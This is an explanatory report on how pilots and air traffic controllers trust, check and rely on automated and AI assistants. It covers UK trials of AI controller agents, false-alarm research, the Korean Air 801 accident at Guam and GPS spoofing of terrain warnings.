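# Trust in AI assistants and the retention of manual skills in aviation

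## What the assistants do and how they fail

Airline pilots and air traffic controllers use software for much of their work. Some of it flies the aircraft, some warns of danger, and a growing part predicts traffic or recommends what to do next. In this report, an "assistant" is any software that warns, predicts, recommends or acts for a pilot or controller. An AI assistant is one whose behaviour comes from training on data or from other AI techniques. Most assistants in service are conventional, meaning that they follow rules that engineers wrote.

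Pilots remain responsible for the flight and air traffic controllers for the traffic, and airlines and regulators count on them to take over when an assistant breaks down or is wrong. To do that, they have to notice the problem and still be able to do the job without help. They may not notice it if they trust the assistant too much, and they may have lost the skill if they have left the work to it for years.

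### Pilots, controllers and traffic managers

A pilot watches the aircraft's speed, height, direction, fuel and systems, and the weather ahead. The pilot flies either by hand, with the stick or control wheel and the engine levers, or by setting targets for the automation. Airliners normally carry at least two pilots. One flies while the other monitors, runs checklists and usually talks to air traffic control.

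Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, called "separation". A "conflict" is a predicted loss of separation. For trainee en-route controllers in the UK, the minimum is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, as Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*.

Responsibility for a flight passes from one controller to the next. Tower controllers handle taxiing, take-off and landing, and still scan the runways by eye, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* (2025). Approach controllers guide departing aircraft away from the airport and merge arriving ones into a line for the runway. En-route controllers manage climb, cruise and descent in blocks of airspace called sectors, some larger than 30,000 cubic miles. They agree with controllers in neighbouring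 sectors where, and at what height, each aircraft will cross the boundary.

Unlike controllers, traffic managers plan flows. They work out how many flights an airport or region can take over the next few hours, and which flights to reroute or delay when there are too many. A bad recommendation to a traffic manager is likely to show up first as delay or an overloaded sector, while one to a controller can bring two aircraft too close together within minutes.

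### The main assistants

The autopilot holds the height, heading or path the pilots select. The flight management system stores the route, calculates the best speeds and heights along it, and can steer the aircraft through the autopilot. Terrain warning systems compare the aircraft's position and height with the ground ahead and sound an alarm if the aircraft is about to hit it. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and issues a command to climb or descend when one comes too close.

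An instruction like that is an advisory, a specific action that an assistant recommends. Pilots have worked with advisories for decades, but controllers mostly have not. Controllers' conflict-detection tools project each aircraft's path forward and flag pairs that may come too close, but Carvell and colleagues report that controllers using the current tools must work out the solution themselves. Conflict-resolution software would also propose the turn or change of level. The closest example they identify is ARGOS, a prototype from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, which is not yet in operation and uses hand-written rules of thumb.

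AI planning tools combine forecasts of weather, demand and congestion to recommend routes or schedules to traffic managers and airline dispatchers. According to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), Alaska Airlines and other carriers use one such tool, Flyways AI, whose maker also built SMART, the planning tool that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using around Washington in September 2026.

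How much an assistant does matters as much as its purpose. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) set out a ten-step scale of automation for decisions. At step 1 the computer offers no help. At step 4 it suggests one course of action, at step 5 it carries that out if the person approves, and at step 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At step 10 it acts without regard to the person. The council wanted tasks with uncertain or risky outcomes to stay low on the scale. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller is predictable, so it could be placed higher. Sending a clearance to a pilot is less predictable, since the pilot may misunderstand or be unable to comply.

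The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) now uses a shorter scale for AI, which EASA (2026) summarised for a conference of aviation authorities:

- Level 0 covers AI that gathers or analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision. A program that cleans up recorded flight data for later study would fit.
- Level 1 covers AI that helps a person to take in information, analyse it or decide, such as a camera system that picks out the runway for pilots on approach.
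- Level 2 covers AI that takes decisions or actions automatically while a person cooperates with it and oversees it, as when software taxis an aircraft and the pilot supervises.
- Level 3 covers operations with little or no human intervention in real time. An uncrewed cargo aircraft with one distant supervisor for a whole fleet would be a case.

Such scales are useful for description but lose detail. A single aircraft may have hundreds of functions, some automated and some not, so no one level describes it. Kaliardos, of the FAA, argued this about automation scales in general in *Enough Fluff* (2022).

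### AI in service and on trial in late 2026

Most of the AI close to daily operations sits at the lower end of EASA's scale, where it plans, predicts or monitors and a person decides. NATS, the main provider of air traffic services in the UK, and its subsidiary Searidge have tested a system called Aimee at Heathrow and at Singapore's Changi airport. Aimee analyses camera images and radio calls and can check, for instance, that an aircraft's tail has cleared the runway. A trial over the North Atlantic in the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28 will use AI to identify flights whose condensation trails would warm the climate. Controllers will pass the small height changes to crews through the usual channels, according to ATI, Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute.

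Regulators have kept machine-learning software away from the most critical functions. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would initially accept machine-learning components only below the highest levels of safety criticality, because experience was limited and some methods of proof did not yet exist. The paper's proposed successor, open for comment in June 2026, extends the guidance to Level 3.

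### Project Bluebird

Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has tested whether AI could do the controller's own job. The partners built a "digital twin" of UK airspace, a simulation that reproduces how real aircraft move, and let software agents control the traffic in it. Researchers have usually tested such agents on simplified traffic, which made it hard to know what a good score meant. Carvell and colleagues tested theirs with the assessments that NATS uses for its trainees.

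The trainees' course lasts five months and includes about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. The agents could rehearse on copies of those exercises, but the developers held back the exam exercises. In the exam, each agent controlled traffic for three 30-minute runs while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A separate assessor then reviewed the reports and graded four competencies, and an agent needed "satisfactory" in all four to pass.

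Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, took the exam, and neither learned its behaviour from data. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon represents each aircraft's plan as a sequence of waypoints and heights, and an algorithm repeatedly varies these in search of safe and efficient plans.

The four competencies were safety, controlling (giving aircraft effective instructions), planning, and coordination with neighbouring sectors. In January 2025, Falcon met the standard only in coordination, and Hawk met it in none. Hawk took the exam again in August and met the standard in everything except safety, so neither agent passed.

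Falcon did well at coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a fixed constraint, but its routes looked unlike anything the college teaches. Hawk improved after its developers changed its logic to detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, the NATS researcher Richard Cannon blamed one agent's failure on limited processing power, which had led the team to cut how far ahead the agent could plan so that it would keep up with real time. That may well explain weak planning, but it does not explain Hawk's safety grade in August, when the other three grades had all risen.

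The assessor noted that both agents kept the aircraft separated, but for the safety grades the college requires a controller to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that would keep the aircraft apart even if no further instruction followed. For example, if one aircraft has to climb through the level of another, the controller can clear it to stop 1,000 feet below the other, which is safe even if the radio then fails. Clearing it all the way up, in the expectation that the two will have passed by then, does not ensure separation. The assessor counted six cases in which Hawk failed to ensure separation, and one unsafe clearance.

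Because these grades depend on judgement, the team checked how closely instructors agreed. At least seven instructors scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their rankings correlated at 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is far above chance, but another instructor might still have graded a given run differently. The instructors were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees.

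The exam also covers only the first stage of a controller's training, in an invented sector. The team left out radio communication and human factors, and fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors beforehand. Three half-hour runs can reveal a flawed technique but very little about rare events. The exam also did not cover learned behaviour. The project has built five mature agents, some of them with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but the two exam rounds in 2025 covered only Hawk and Falcon, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026). That paper describes current agents as close to human performance in routine traffic, and certified use in live operations as a long-term challenge. An intermediate step would be the "shadow" trial that Karp and Iannotta described in the magazine *Aerospace America*, which the partners planned for 2026.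 In this trial, an agent receives live traffic data, but its instructions go only to simulated aircraft.

No controller worked alongside Hawk or Falcon in the exam, so the grades measure only how the agents performed, not how a person would use their advice.

### Four kinds of failure

Assistants can fail in several ways, some more visible to the user than others. The most obvious is an announced loss, in which something stops working and everyone can tell. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that in September 2026 a railway construction crew in New Jersey accidentally cut a fibre line, causing a telecommunications outage that led the FAA to pause flights across the Northeast. In 1998 the National Research Council cited a similar accident, in which a construction worker with a digger cut the power to New York's approach control facility, as the sort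 of failure that no reliability analyst would have predicted.

A silent loss leaves the screen looking the same. If a conflict alert stops working while the radar picture continues, the controller sees no alerts, just as they would with a working system in quiet traffic. Learned software can also fail gradually through data drift, in which traffic changes until it no longer resembles the training data and accuracy falls without any fault message. EASA advises aviation authorities to ask how an operator would detect this drift.

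In other cases the assistant is running and its output is wrong but looks normal. Hawk's clearances are an example. Aircraft moved through the sector, no two came too close, and a casual observer would have seen competent control. Only an instructor who checked each clearance against the taught method found the ones that would have been unsafe if anything had gone wrong.

Finally, an assistant can work as designed but in conditions its designers did not anticipate. James Kuchar of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory told Scientific American that TCAS is very successful but tends to give false alarms when aircraft fly close together, which they do more often now than when engineers designed the system in the 1980s. Pilots and controllers therefore get warnings they do not need, which TCAS's successor, ACAS X, is partly meant to reduce.

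### Whether learned systems are different

Hawk and TCAS both run on logic that people wrote, so systems without machine learning can also make plausible errors and meet conditions they are unsuited to. Machine learning may make these problems harder to anticipate. With conventional software, an engineer can trace each rule back to a requirement and test it at its limits. With a learned system, the designer chooses the data and the training method, but the behaviour depends on a large number of numerical settings that nobody wrote and few people can interpret. EASA considers such models harder to verify than rule-based software for this reason. A reviewer has no faulty line of code to find, and an error may occur in a situation that looks, to a person, like many others that the system handled well.

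The limits of a learned system are also hard to state, because they depend on what its training data happened to contain. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES, 2025) noted that organisations often expect users to make up for an AI's weaknesses with their own judgement, even though those weaknesses are hidden from the users and sometimes from the developers too. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a Bluebird agent that avoids learned decisions altogether. Mallard picks from a list of standard manoeuvres and is designed to simulate each one before use, with changes in wind, slow pilot responses and fifteen minutes of lost communication. It is meant only for airspace with fixed, GPS-guided routes, which is a narrow limit but one a controller could be sure of.

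These points are inferred from how the systems work, and there is no long record of learned assistants in control rooms to test them against. Kaliardos thinks the difference for users is easy to exaggerate, because pilots and controllers respond to what a tool does and displays, and it is usually irrelevant to them whether a neural network or a hand-written rule produced the result. He took recommendations from a report on human-AI teams, including that people must be able to predict the system's behaviour and develop appropriate trust in it, and found that "automation" could replace "AI" equally well in all of them. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes the tools introduced so far as "just more automation" because the pilot or controller remains in command.

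Kaliardos makes one exception, for explainability, because some learned systems cannot explain their output and a user may need an explanation. This exception matters a lot for advisories, since a controller who cannot find out why a tool recommends a turn, or whether its training included traffic like today's, has little basis for deciding whether to follow it. The rest of his argument is persuasive, and if he is right, decades of experiments with ordinary autopilots and alerts are still a good guide to how people will behave with learned ones.

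## What it means to trust an assistant the right amount

An air traffic controller who cannot find out why a tool recommends turning an aircraft still has to follow the advice, reject it or take time to check it. Researchers were studying that choice long before machine learning reached aviation, usually as a question of trust. In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling, a habit or a judgment about the machine, and the research is hard to follow without distinguishing these meanings.

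### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of following the assistant's advice or leaving a task to it. Trustworthiness is how well the assistant performs in the situation at hand, regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

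People tend to rely on what they trust, but reliance also depends on other things. Lee and See mention workload, self-confidence, the time available and the effort of switching the automation on. A controller might think little of her conflict-detection tool because she has seen it miss climbing aircraft. On a quiet morning she has five aircraft, which make ten pairs, and she compares every pair herself. In the afternoon peak she has twenty aircraft, which make 190 pairs, and the radio hardly stops, so she looks mainly at the pairs the tool flags. She is now relying heavily on the tool, although her opinion of it has not changed.

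A pilot may trust the flight management system completely and still fly by hand after a late runway change, because there isn't enough time to reprogram the system. How often people use a tool is therefore weak evidence of whether they trust it.

Whether the controller is making a mistake in the afternoon depends on how well she would do without the tool. The National Research Council drew on experiments by Lee and Moray to argue that people can trust a tool the right amount only if they also judge their own manual performance correctly. If she would miss more conflicts by scanning 190 pairs herself than the tool misses, relying on it is safer, even if she dislikes it.

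### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the assistant can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the assistant's capability and distrust when trust falls short of it. They add two properties of trust to calibration, because trust can match capability on average and still be of little use.

Resolution is how much trust changes when a tool's capability changes. Suppose a tool predicts the paths of cruising aircraft almost perfectly but is often wrong about climbing ones. If a controller's confidence only slips from "very good" to "good" when the traffic starts to climb, her trust has poor resolution. Trust can also vary in specificity. It has functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions, as when a pilot trusts an autopilot to hold altitude but doubts how it will handle a particular descent mode.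 It has temporal specificity when it follows changes from one moment or situation to the next, such as a sensor degrading or the weather turning.

Poorly matched trust leads to two kinds of error, which Parasuraman and Riley named in 1997. Misuse is relying on an assistant when one should not. The usual example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose satellite-based navigation failed without any obvious warning. The ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground off Nantucket, and the National Research Council notes that the crew did not monitor other position information that would have revealed the error. Disuse is rejecting an assistant that would have helped. Lee and See cite paper mills where operators refused to use automatic controllers. According to the National Research Council, air traffic controllers were at first wary of software that automatically hands flights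 over to the next sector, but accepted it once they saw how much work it saved.

A trusting temperament does not seem to cause misuse. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people took a questionnaire meant to measure their tendency to become complacent about automation and check it too little. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, those who scored high detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine. The result is a reason not to treat general scepticism as a safeguard.

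### Two assistants that are both right 95% of the time

Two hypothetical tools recommend turns to keep aircraft apart, and each gives correct advice 95% of the time over a year. The first tool's errors are random, so any given advisory has a 5% chance of being wrong. The second tool is always right in clear weather, but one in ten of its advisories concerns traffic near a thunderstorm, and half of those are wrong, so its overall error rate is also 5%.

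A controller who can check only one advisory in ten will catch about a tenth of the random tool's errors, even if every check is perfect, because nothing distinguishes the bad advisories from the good ones. The same number of checks can catch all of the storm tool's errors if the controller checks the advisories near storms. Someone who knows only the 95% figure will check the storm tool needlessly in clear weather and far too little in storms.

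The storm tool is therefore the better tool for a controller who knows its weakness, but possibly the more dangerous one for a controller who does not. Its errors cluster when pilots are asking for detours and the controller is busiest. Experience may also mislead a controller who has seen the tool make no errors in three months of clear weather.

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust: performance (what the automation has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A good record in clear weather is performance information, and it will not reveal the storm problem however long it gets. Process information might reveal it, for example if the controller learns that the software assumes aircraft will fly straight along their planned routes. Process information is harder to supply for a learned system, whose limits are difficult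 to state. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society wants AI systems in safety-critical work to show users, in real time, how reliable they are in the current situation as well as in general. Such a display would help with the storm tool only if the software could detect when it was close to conditions it could not handle reliably.

### When checking is worth it

Nobody can check everything, so a user needs some way to decide when a check is worth the time. The reasoning is the same for a pilot, a controller or anyone else, and it takes four quantities:

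- *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that checking would catch the error.
- *H* is the harm that catching it would avert.
- *C* is the cost of checking, including whatever the person neglects in the meantime.

Let *L* be the loss when wrong advice goes uncaught, and *R* the smaller loss that remains when someone catches it in time. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a check, the person pays *C* for certain, then loses *L* if the advice is wrong and the check misses it, or *R* if the check catches it. The expected loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *pdR*. Subtracting one from the other, and writing *H* for *L* − *R*, gives the rule:

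**Check when *p* × *d* × *H* > *C*.**

As an invented example, suppose that a wrong advisory creates 300 seconds of extra work for the controller if nobody catches it early, that a check takes 10 seconds, and that a check catches 80% of errors. For the random tool, a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 300 = 12 seconds on average, slightly more than the 10 it takes. In heavy traffic, when each second of attention is worth twice as much, those 10 seconds count as 20 and checking is no longer worthwhile. Checking the storm tool is never worthwhile in clear weather. Near a storm, where half its advice is wrong, a check saves 120 seconds on average, so the controller should check even at the busiest time. If the possible harm is a collision rather than extra work, *H* becomes so large that checking is nearly always worthwhile when there is time for it.

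The quantity *d* is easy to overestimate. A check is useful only if it draws on evidence unaffected by the assistant's fault, so comparing one GPS-based display with another reveals very little when the GPS position is wrong. The value of *d* also depends on the person checking. A controller who has lost the skill of projecting two flight paths in her head may look carefully at a bad advisory and find nothing wrong with it.

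The rule also doesn't account for the harm checking can do when people overrule good advice. Suppose an assistant is wrong once in 1,000 times, and a person who checks it catches 80% of its errors but also rejects 2% of its correct advice. That person will reject about 25 good advisories for every bad one. When time is short and wrongly rejecting an advisory is dangerous, it may be better to follow the assistant at once. This is why pilots are trained to obey a collision-avoidance command first and discuss it afterwards.

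### Why most alerts can be false

An alert raises the question of trust in a different form, since the user has to judge what it means when it sounds and also what it means when it stays silent. Suppose that 1 pair of aircraft in 1,000 is in conflict. An alert catches 99% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 1% of the safe pairs. Among 100,000 pairs, the results would be:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
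|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, or about 9%, are real. The alert is good at telling conflicts from safe pairs, but there are so many safe pairs that even a 1% error rate among them produces far more false alerts than true ones. The National Research Council gives a more extreme example, in which one event in 1,000 is dangerous and a system catches 99.9% of the dangerous events but raises a false alarm on 5.9% of the safe ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

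The table also shows that overall accuracy is a poor measure of an alert's usefulness. This alert classifies 99% of pairs correctly, but one that never sounded would classify 99.9% correctly while missing every conflict.

A controller who knows that only 9% of alerts are real, and so expects each one to be false, would usually still be wrong to ignore them. An alert raises the chance that a given pair of aircraft is in conflict from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11, a ninetyfold increase. If each alert takes ten seconds to assess, the controller spends just under two minutes for each real conflict found, which is worthwhile if the alternative is a possible collision.

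Silence is much more informative. When there is no alert for a pair of aircraft, the chance that they are in conflict is about 1 in 99,000. A user of this system should therefore have modest confidence in its alerts and great confidence in its silence, and a single trust rating cannot express both. Human-factors researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and distinguish it from depending on the alarm to sound when something is wrong.

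The proportion of true alerts also changes from place to place. In crowded airspace where 1 pair in 50 is in conflict, the same alert would be right about two-thirds of the time. Designers can reduce false alerts by making the software less sensitive, but then it will miss more conflicts. For half the alerts to be real at the original rate of conflicts, without more conflicts being missed, the software would have to flag about 0.1% of safe pairs instead of 1%. Because a missed conflict can be catastrophic, designers normally accept the false alerts.

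### Do false alarms teach people to ignore true ones?

The "cry wolf" hypothesis is that people who hear many false alarms become slower to respond to true ones, or stop responding. Pilots heard many false alarms when terrain warnings and TCAS were new, and the National Research Council reports that they initially trusted both systems less than they should have. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) describes a laboratory experiment in which student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while an alert helped them watch for other aircraft. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, they complied with it less. Their tracking improved, presumably because they were interrupting it less often.

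The best test in real traffic found no evidence that false alarms lead controllers to neglect true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, studied radar tracks and controllers' actions around 495 conflict alerts at US en-route centres. These alerts sound when the software predicts that two aircraft are about to lose separation. Overall, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts did not miss more true alerts or answer them later.

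Controllers at those centres did leave more alerts unanswered, but they responded no more slowly, and there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference version of the study with 497 alerts from five facilities, put the false-alert rate at 47% and also found no link between that rate and losses of separation. Controllers were watching the traffic themselves, and in many cases had changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded.

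An earlier analysis, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), found the same habit. The FAA had commissioned it after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. It examined recordings of 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings from 22 facilities. Controllers at en-route centres did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts and 91% of the low-altitude warnings. At approach units and towers, the figures were 44% and 61%. No operational error followed any of these unanswered alerts or warnings. When controllers did act on a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time.

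Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81–87% of the conflict alerts were a nuisance or unnecessary. The figure in the study by Wickens and colleagues was much lower, at 45%, but Allendoerfer and colleagues also counted alerts that were correct by the software's rules but gave the controller no useful information. They warned that so many unhelpful alerts could desensitise controllers and recommended that the FAA make reducing them a top priority. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the alert's logic. The records support the complaint about interruptions better than the fear of desensitisation, since a controller who has already dealt with a conflict loses nothing by ignoring the alert.

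The comparison of US centres could have missed a modest effect, though, because it covered only five facilities and none had a false-alert rate near zero. It also found, less reassuringly, that when the geometry of a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers depended more on the system to point it out, yet complied less with its alerts. In these cases, controllers are least likely to have already seen the problem themselves.

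Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts that a control system in West African upper airspace produced between January and November 2023. Only two were genuine. Of the false alerts, 229 involved a single aircraft, typically because the system failed to merge the aircraft's radar position with the position it broadcast and treated them as two aircraft in the same place. Another 29 involved no aircraft.

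Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 73% said they analysed each alert before acknowledging it, and 27% said they inhibited it because there were so many alerts. Nearly three-quarters said the false alerts increased their workload. No incident resulted, and the controllers had other, more accurate tools that showed conflicts earlier. But only two alerts in eleven months were true, which is too few to show whether the controllers who inhibited alerts would have caught a conflict they had not foreseen.

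All of these systems are conventional software. The evidence suggests that false alarms do the most damage when the alarm is the user's main source of information, and little when skilled people are already following the situation. Student pilots busy with a tracking task are closer to the first case, and en-route controllers to the second. If controllers come to leave conflict detection to an AI assistant, their situation will become more like the students', and the reassuring field results may no longer apply to them.

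### The inhibited warning at Guam

False alarms can also lead an organisation to switch off a warning for everyone. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, was approaching Guam at night. The part of the landing system that guides aircraft down at the correct angle was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, staying above a set minimum height at each stage. They descended too early and hit Nimitz Hill, about three miles from the airport. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died.

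The FAA had a ground-based assistant for this situation, a minimum safe altitude warning that gives controllers a visual and audible alarm when an aircraft is below a safe height or about to be, so that they can tell the pilots. At Guam, the FAA had intentionally inhibited it. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, a later account of the accident, gives "reliability concerns" as the reason. FlightGlobal reported that controllers had turned off the audible alarm because of nuisance alerts.

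The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, mainly blamed the crew. In *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), it found that the captain had not properly briefed or flown the approach and that the other two crew members had not monitored him effectively. It said the captain's fatigue and the airline's training contributed to these failures. It also said the inhibited warning and the FAA's poor management of the warning system contributed to the accident.

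Controllers could still follow the flight on radar. According to the NTSB's letter to the FAA, *Safety Recommendation* (2000), the approach controller passed the flight to the tower and then stopped monitoring it, although the rules required him to continue. His terminal radar display would have shown the aircraft crossing a checkpoint almost 800 feet below the required altitude of 2,000 feet. He told investigators that he had been busy with other duties, but the transcripts record no activity from 21 seconds before the crash until well over a minute after it. A separate warning on his en-route display was working, but it began only about six seconds before impact.

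At Guam, the decision to inhibit the alarm system had removed the true alarms along with the false ones, so no controller heard a true alarm and dismissed it. The remaining safeguard was a person's attention, which had moved elsewhere. Guam is sometimes cited as an example of the cry-wolf effect, but it is one only in a loose sense. Someone who grows sceptical of an alarm can still be persuaded by the next one, especially if other evidence agrees with it. Switching the alarm off ends the interruptions but also removes any chance of a useful warning.

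### False terrain warnings from spoofed GPS

Airline crews now face a similar problem with cockpit terrain warnings because of spoofing, the transmission of fake satellite-navigation signals strong enough to drown out the real ones. Spoofing makes a satellite receiver calculate the wrong position. The look-ahead part of the terrain warning system takes its position directly from that receiver, as the pilots' federation IFALPA (2025) explains, so it may sound an alarm over open sea or stay silent in front of a mountain.

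GPS spoofing is common near conflict zones, including the Middle East, the Baltic and the Black Sea. Katie Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (2026), for CNN, describes crews hearing "Terrain ahead. Pull up!" while flying at a safe height. In Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, a manager at the avionics maker Honeywell cited EASA's count of 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, a quarter of them during approach, and said the true number might be 50 times higher. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, has published a report by a 2024 workgroup on spoofing, which found that terrain warning systems did not work correctly after spoofing, even when the GPS signal had returned. The group ranked this as its greatest safety concern and wrote of an "increasing normalization of risk".

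Pilots may not realise that their GPS signal is being spoofed. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) put 30 student pilots through three simulated flights in which distances, headings or speeds on the main display became false. No alarm sounded, but a moving map or independent instruments remained correct. The least experienced students took 52 seconds on average to respond, and the most experienced took 42. All of them at first seemed to assume that an instrument or radio had failed. Experienced students coped better overall, which the researchers connected with their habit of comparing several sources. These students had also rated their trust in GPS slightly higher beforehand, though that difference could be due to chance.

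The participants were students flying a simulated light aircraft without a second pilot or a controller to help, and the experiment did not include terrain warnings. Still, it shows how hard it is to recognise the source of a false reading, even with correct information in view. In an airliner, some of that information may be missing because, according to IFALPA, certain navigation systems adopt the false satellite position even while the aircraft's other position sources remain accurate. EASA's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) stresses that the aircraft remains fully controllable, but that the added workload and uncertainty can be significant, especially in bad weather or busy airspace.

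Airlines have responded by telling crews when to disbelieve the alarm. The Wall Street Journal (2024) reported that crews may be instructed before flight to turn off certain features or ignore false commands to pull up, and that some crews had pulled up unnecessarily. A manager at a European airline described a stricter policy in GPS Daily's *False GPS signal surge makes life hard for pilots*. Crews there must fly the emergency climb the first time the alarm sounds, even if they believe it is false, and then analyse what happened. If it sounds again and the analysis has found no danger, they turn it off and rely on the systems that are still active.

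This differs from what happened at Guam, because the crew switches off one function on one flight, after looking for a reason to leave it on. But the risk is related, because the function will not warn of real terrain either until the crew switches it back on. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, expects pilots to grow used to false warnings and ignore real ones. The laboratory results make that plausible, but the evidence so far consists of incident reports and expert concern. It includes no measurement of how crews with long exposure to spoofing respond to a genuine warning.

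The checking rule helps explain why crews should not treat every alarm the same way. At 35,000 feet, with the ordinary pressure altimeters in agreement, a terrain warning must be false because no mountain is that high, and an abrupt climb would only add risk. On approach in cloud among hills, the warning could be real. A needless climb there takes a few minutes and some fuel, while ignoring a real alarm may kill everyone on board, so even a 1% chance that the alarm is real would justify the climb. *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* (2024) tells crews to agree before the flight how they will treat terrain alerts in cruise, alerts on approach below the minimum safe altitude, and a repeated alert on a second approach, so they do not have to decide in the seconds after the alarm sounds.

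## Why controllers and pilots accept or reject AI advice

An airline can tell its crews before take-off how to respond to a terrain warning, but controllers get no such instructions for most of what their tools show them. They consult the tools throughout a shift, usually on small questions, and largely work out for themselves when to believe the answers.

### How UK controllers judge their tools

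For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed controllers at work in two UK operations rooms and used interviews to check their interpretations. The tools in those rooms include conflict detection, which works from the clearances controllers have issued. AI agents for the same job are still at the research stage, so the findings concern conventional tools.

Controllers could not manage current traffic levels without the tools, but they did not simply follow the tools' suggestions. They knew from their own or a colleague's experience which unusual situations required checking a tool's output, and they partly understood how each tool works. When in doubt, they compared one tool with another, and their training had taught them never to base a decision on tools alone. In Lee and See's terms, the controllers had performance information and process information. They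 also had an independent source to check against.

An earlier paper from the same fieldwork, Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, draws on conversations of about an hour each with 12 controllers. One described a tool that flagged many possible conflicts whenever the controller wanted to climb an aircraft. At least half were never conflicts, and the skill lay in weeding those out. Another controller thought that about 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but described slowing down in certain situations: "I've been caught out here before." This controller had high trust in the tool in most traffic and less in a few situations the controller could recognise. Trust of this kind would make the hypothetical storm tool safe to use.

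Much of this knowledge passes between colleagues. UK controllers work in "watches", groups that share the same shift pattern for long periods. Members tell each other what a tool is good for, and watches differ in how they use the same equipment. Controllers also adjust to each other. A controller may leave parts of a handover between sectors unspoken with a familiar colleague, and take shortcuts that save time and fuel. With someone newly qualified, the controller is more explicit and cautious, and relies on the assumption that anyone who has passed the training can do the job.

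Controllers would have no experience of working with an AI agent when it was first introduced to the watch, so they would have to learn its weak spots, and perhaps relearn them after each major software update. The agent would also need some equivalent of the qualification, which neither Hawk nor Falcon has.

Observation of this kind is good at revealing habits that a questionnaire would miss, but it doesn't provide rates. The controllers said they were cautious when caution was warranted, and the safety record of UK airspace makes that believable, but nobody compared a log of the tools' errors with a log of the controllers' responses.

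### Why a high acceptance rate can mislead

Experiments on proposed AI tools usually measure acceptance and stated trust. Acceptance is how often people take the advice, or how willing they are to have the tool at all. Stated trust is how confident they say they feel when a researcher asks. Neither is the same as correct reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

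Suppose that two controllers each receive 100 advisories, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad:

| | Good advisories accepted | Bad advisories accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Controller B | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% |

If nine in ten AI recommendations are good, a controller who judges every case correctly will have the same acceptance rate as one who accepts nine in ten without being able to tell good advice from bad.

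In general, if *p* is the share of advice that is wrong, *g* the share of good advice a person accepts and *b* the share of bad advice a person accepts, then

**acceptance rate = (1 − *p*) × *g* + *p* × *b*.**

In an experiment where all the advice is sound, *p* is zero and the second term vanishes, so the experiment measures *g* but not *b*, which matters most for safety. Only an experiment with some wrong advice can show whether trust is calibrated, and the main experiments with controllers describe no wrong advice. These experiments still show what makes controllers more likely to accept advice, but a feature that raises acceptance is beneficial only if it raises *g* more than *b*.

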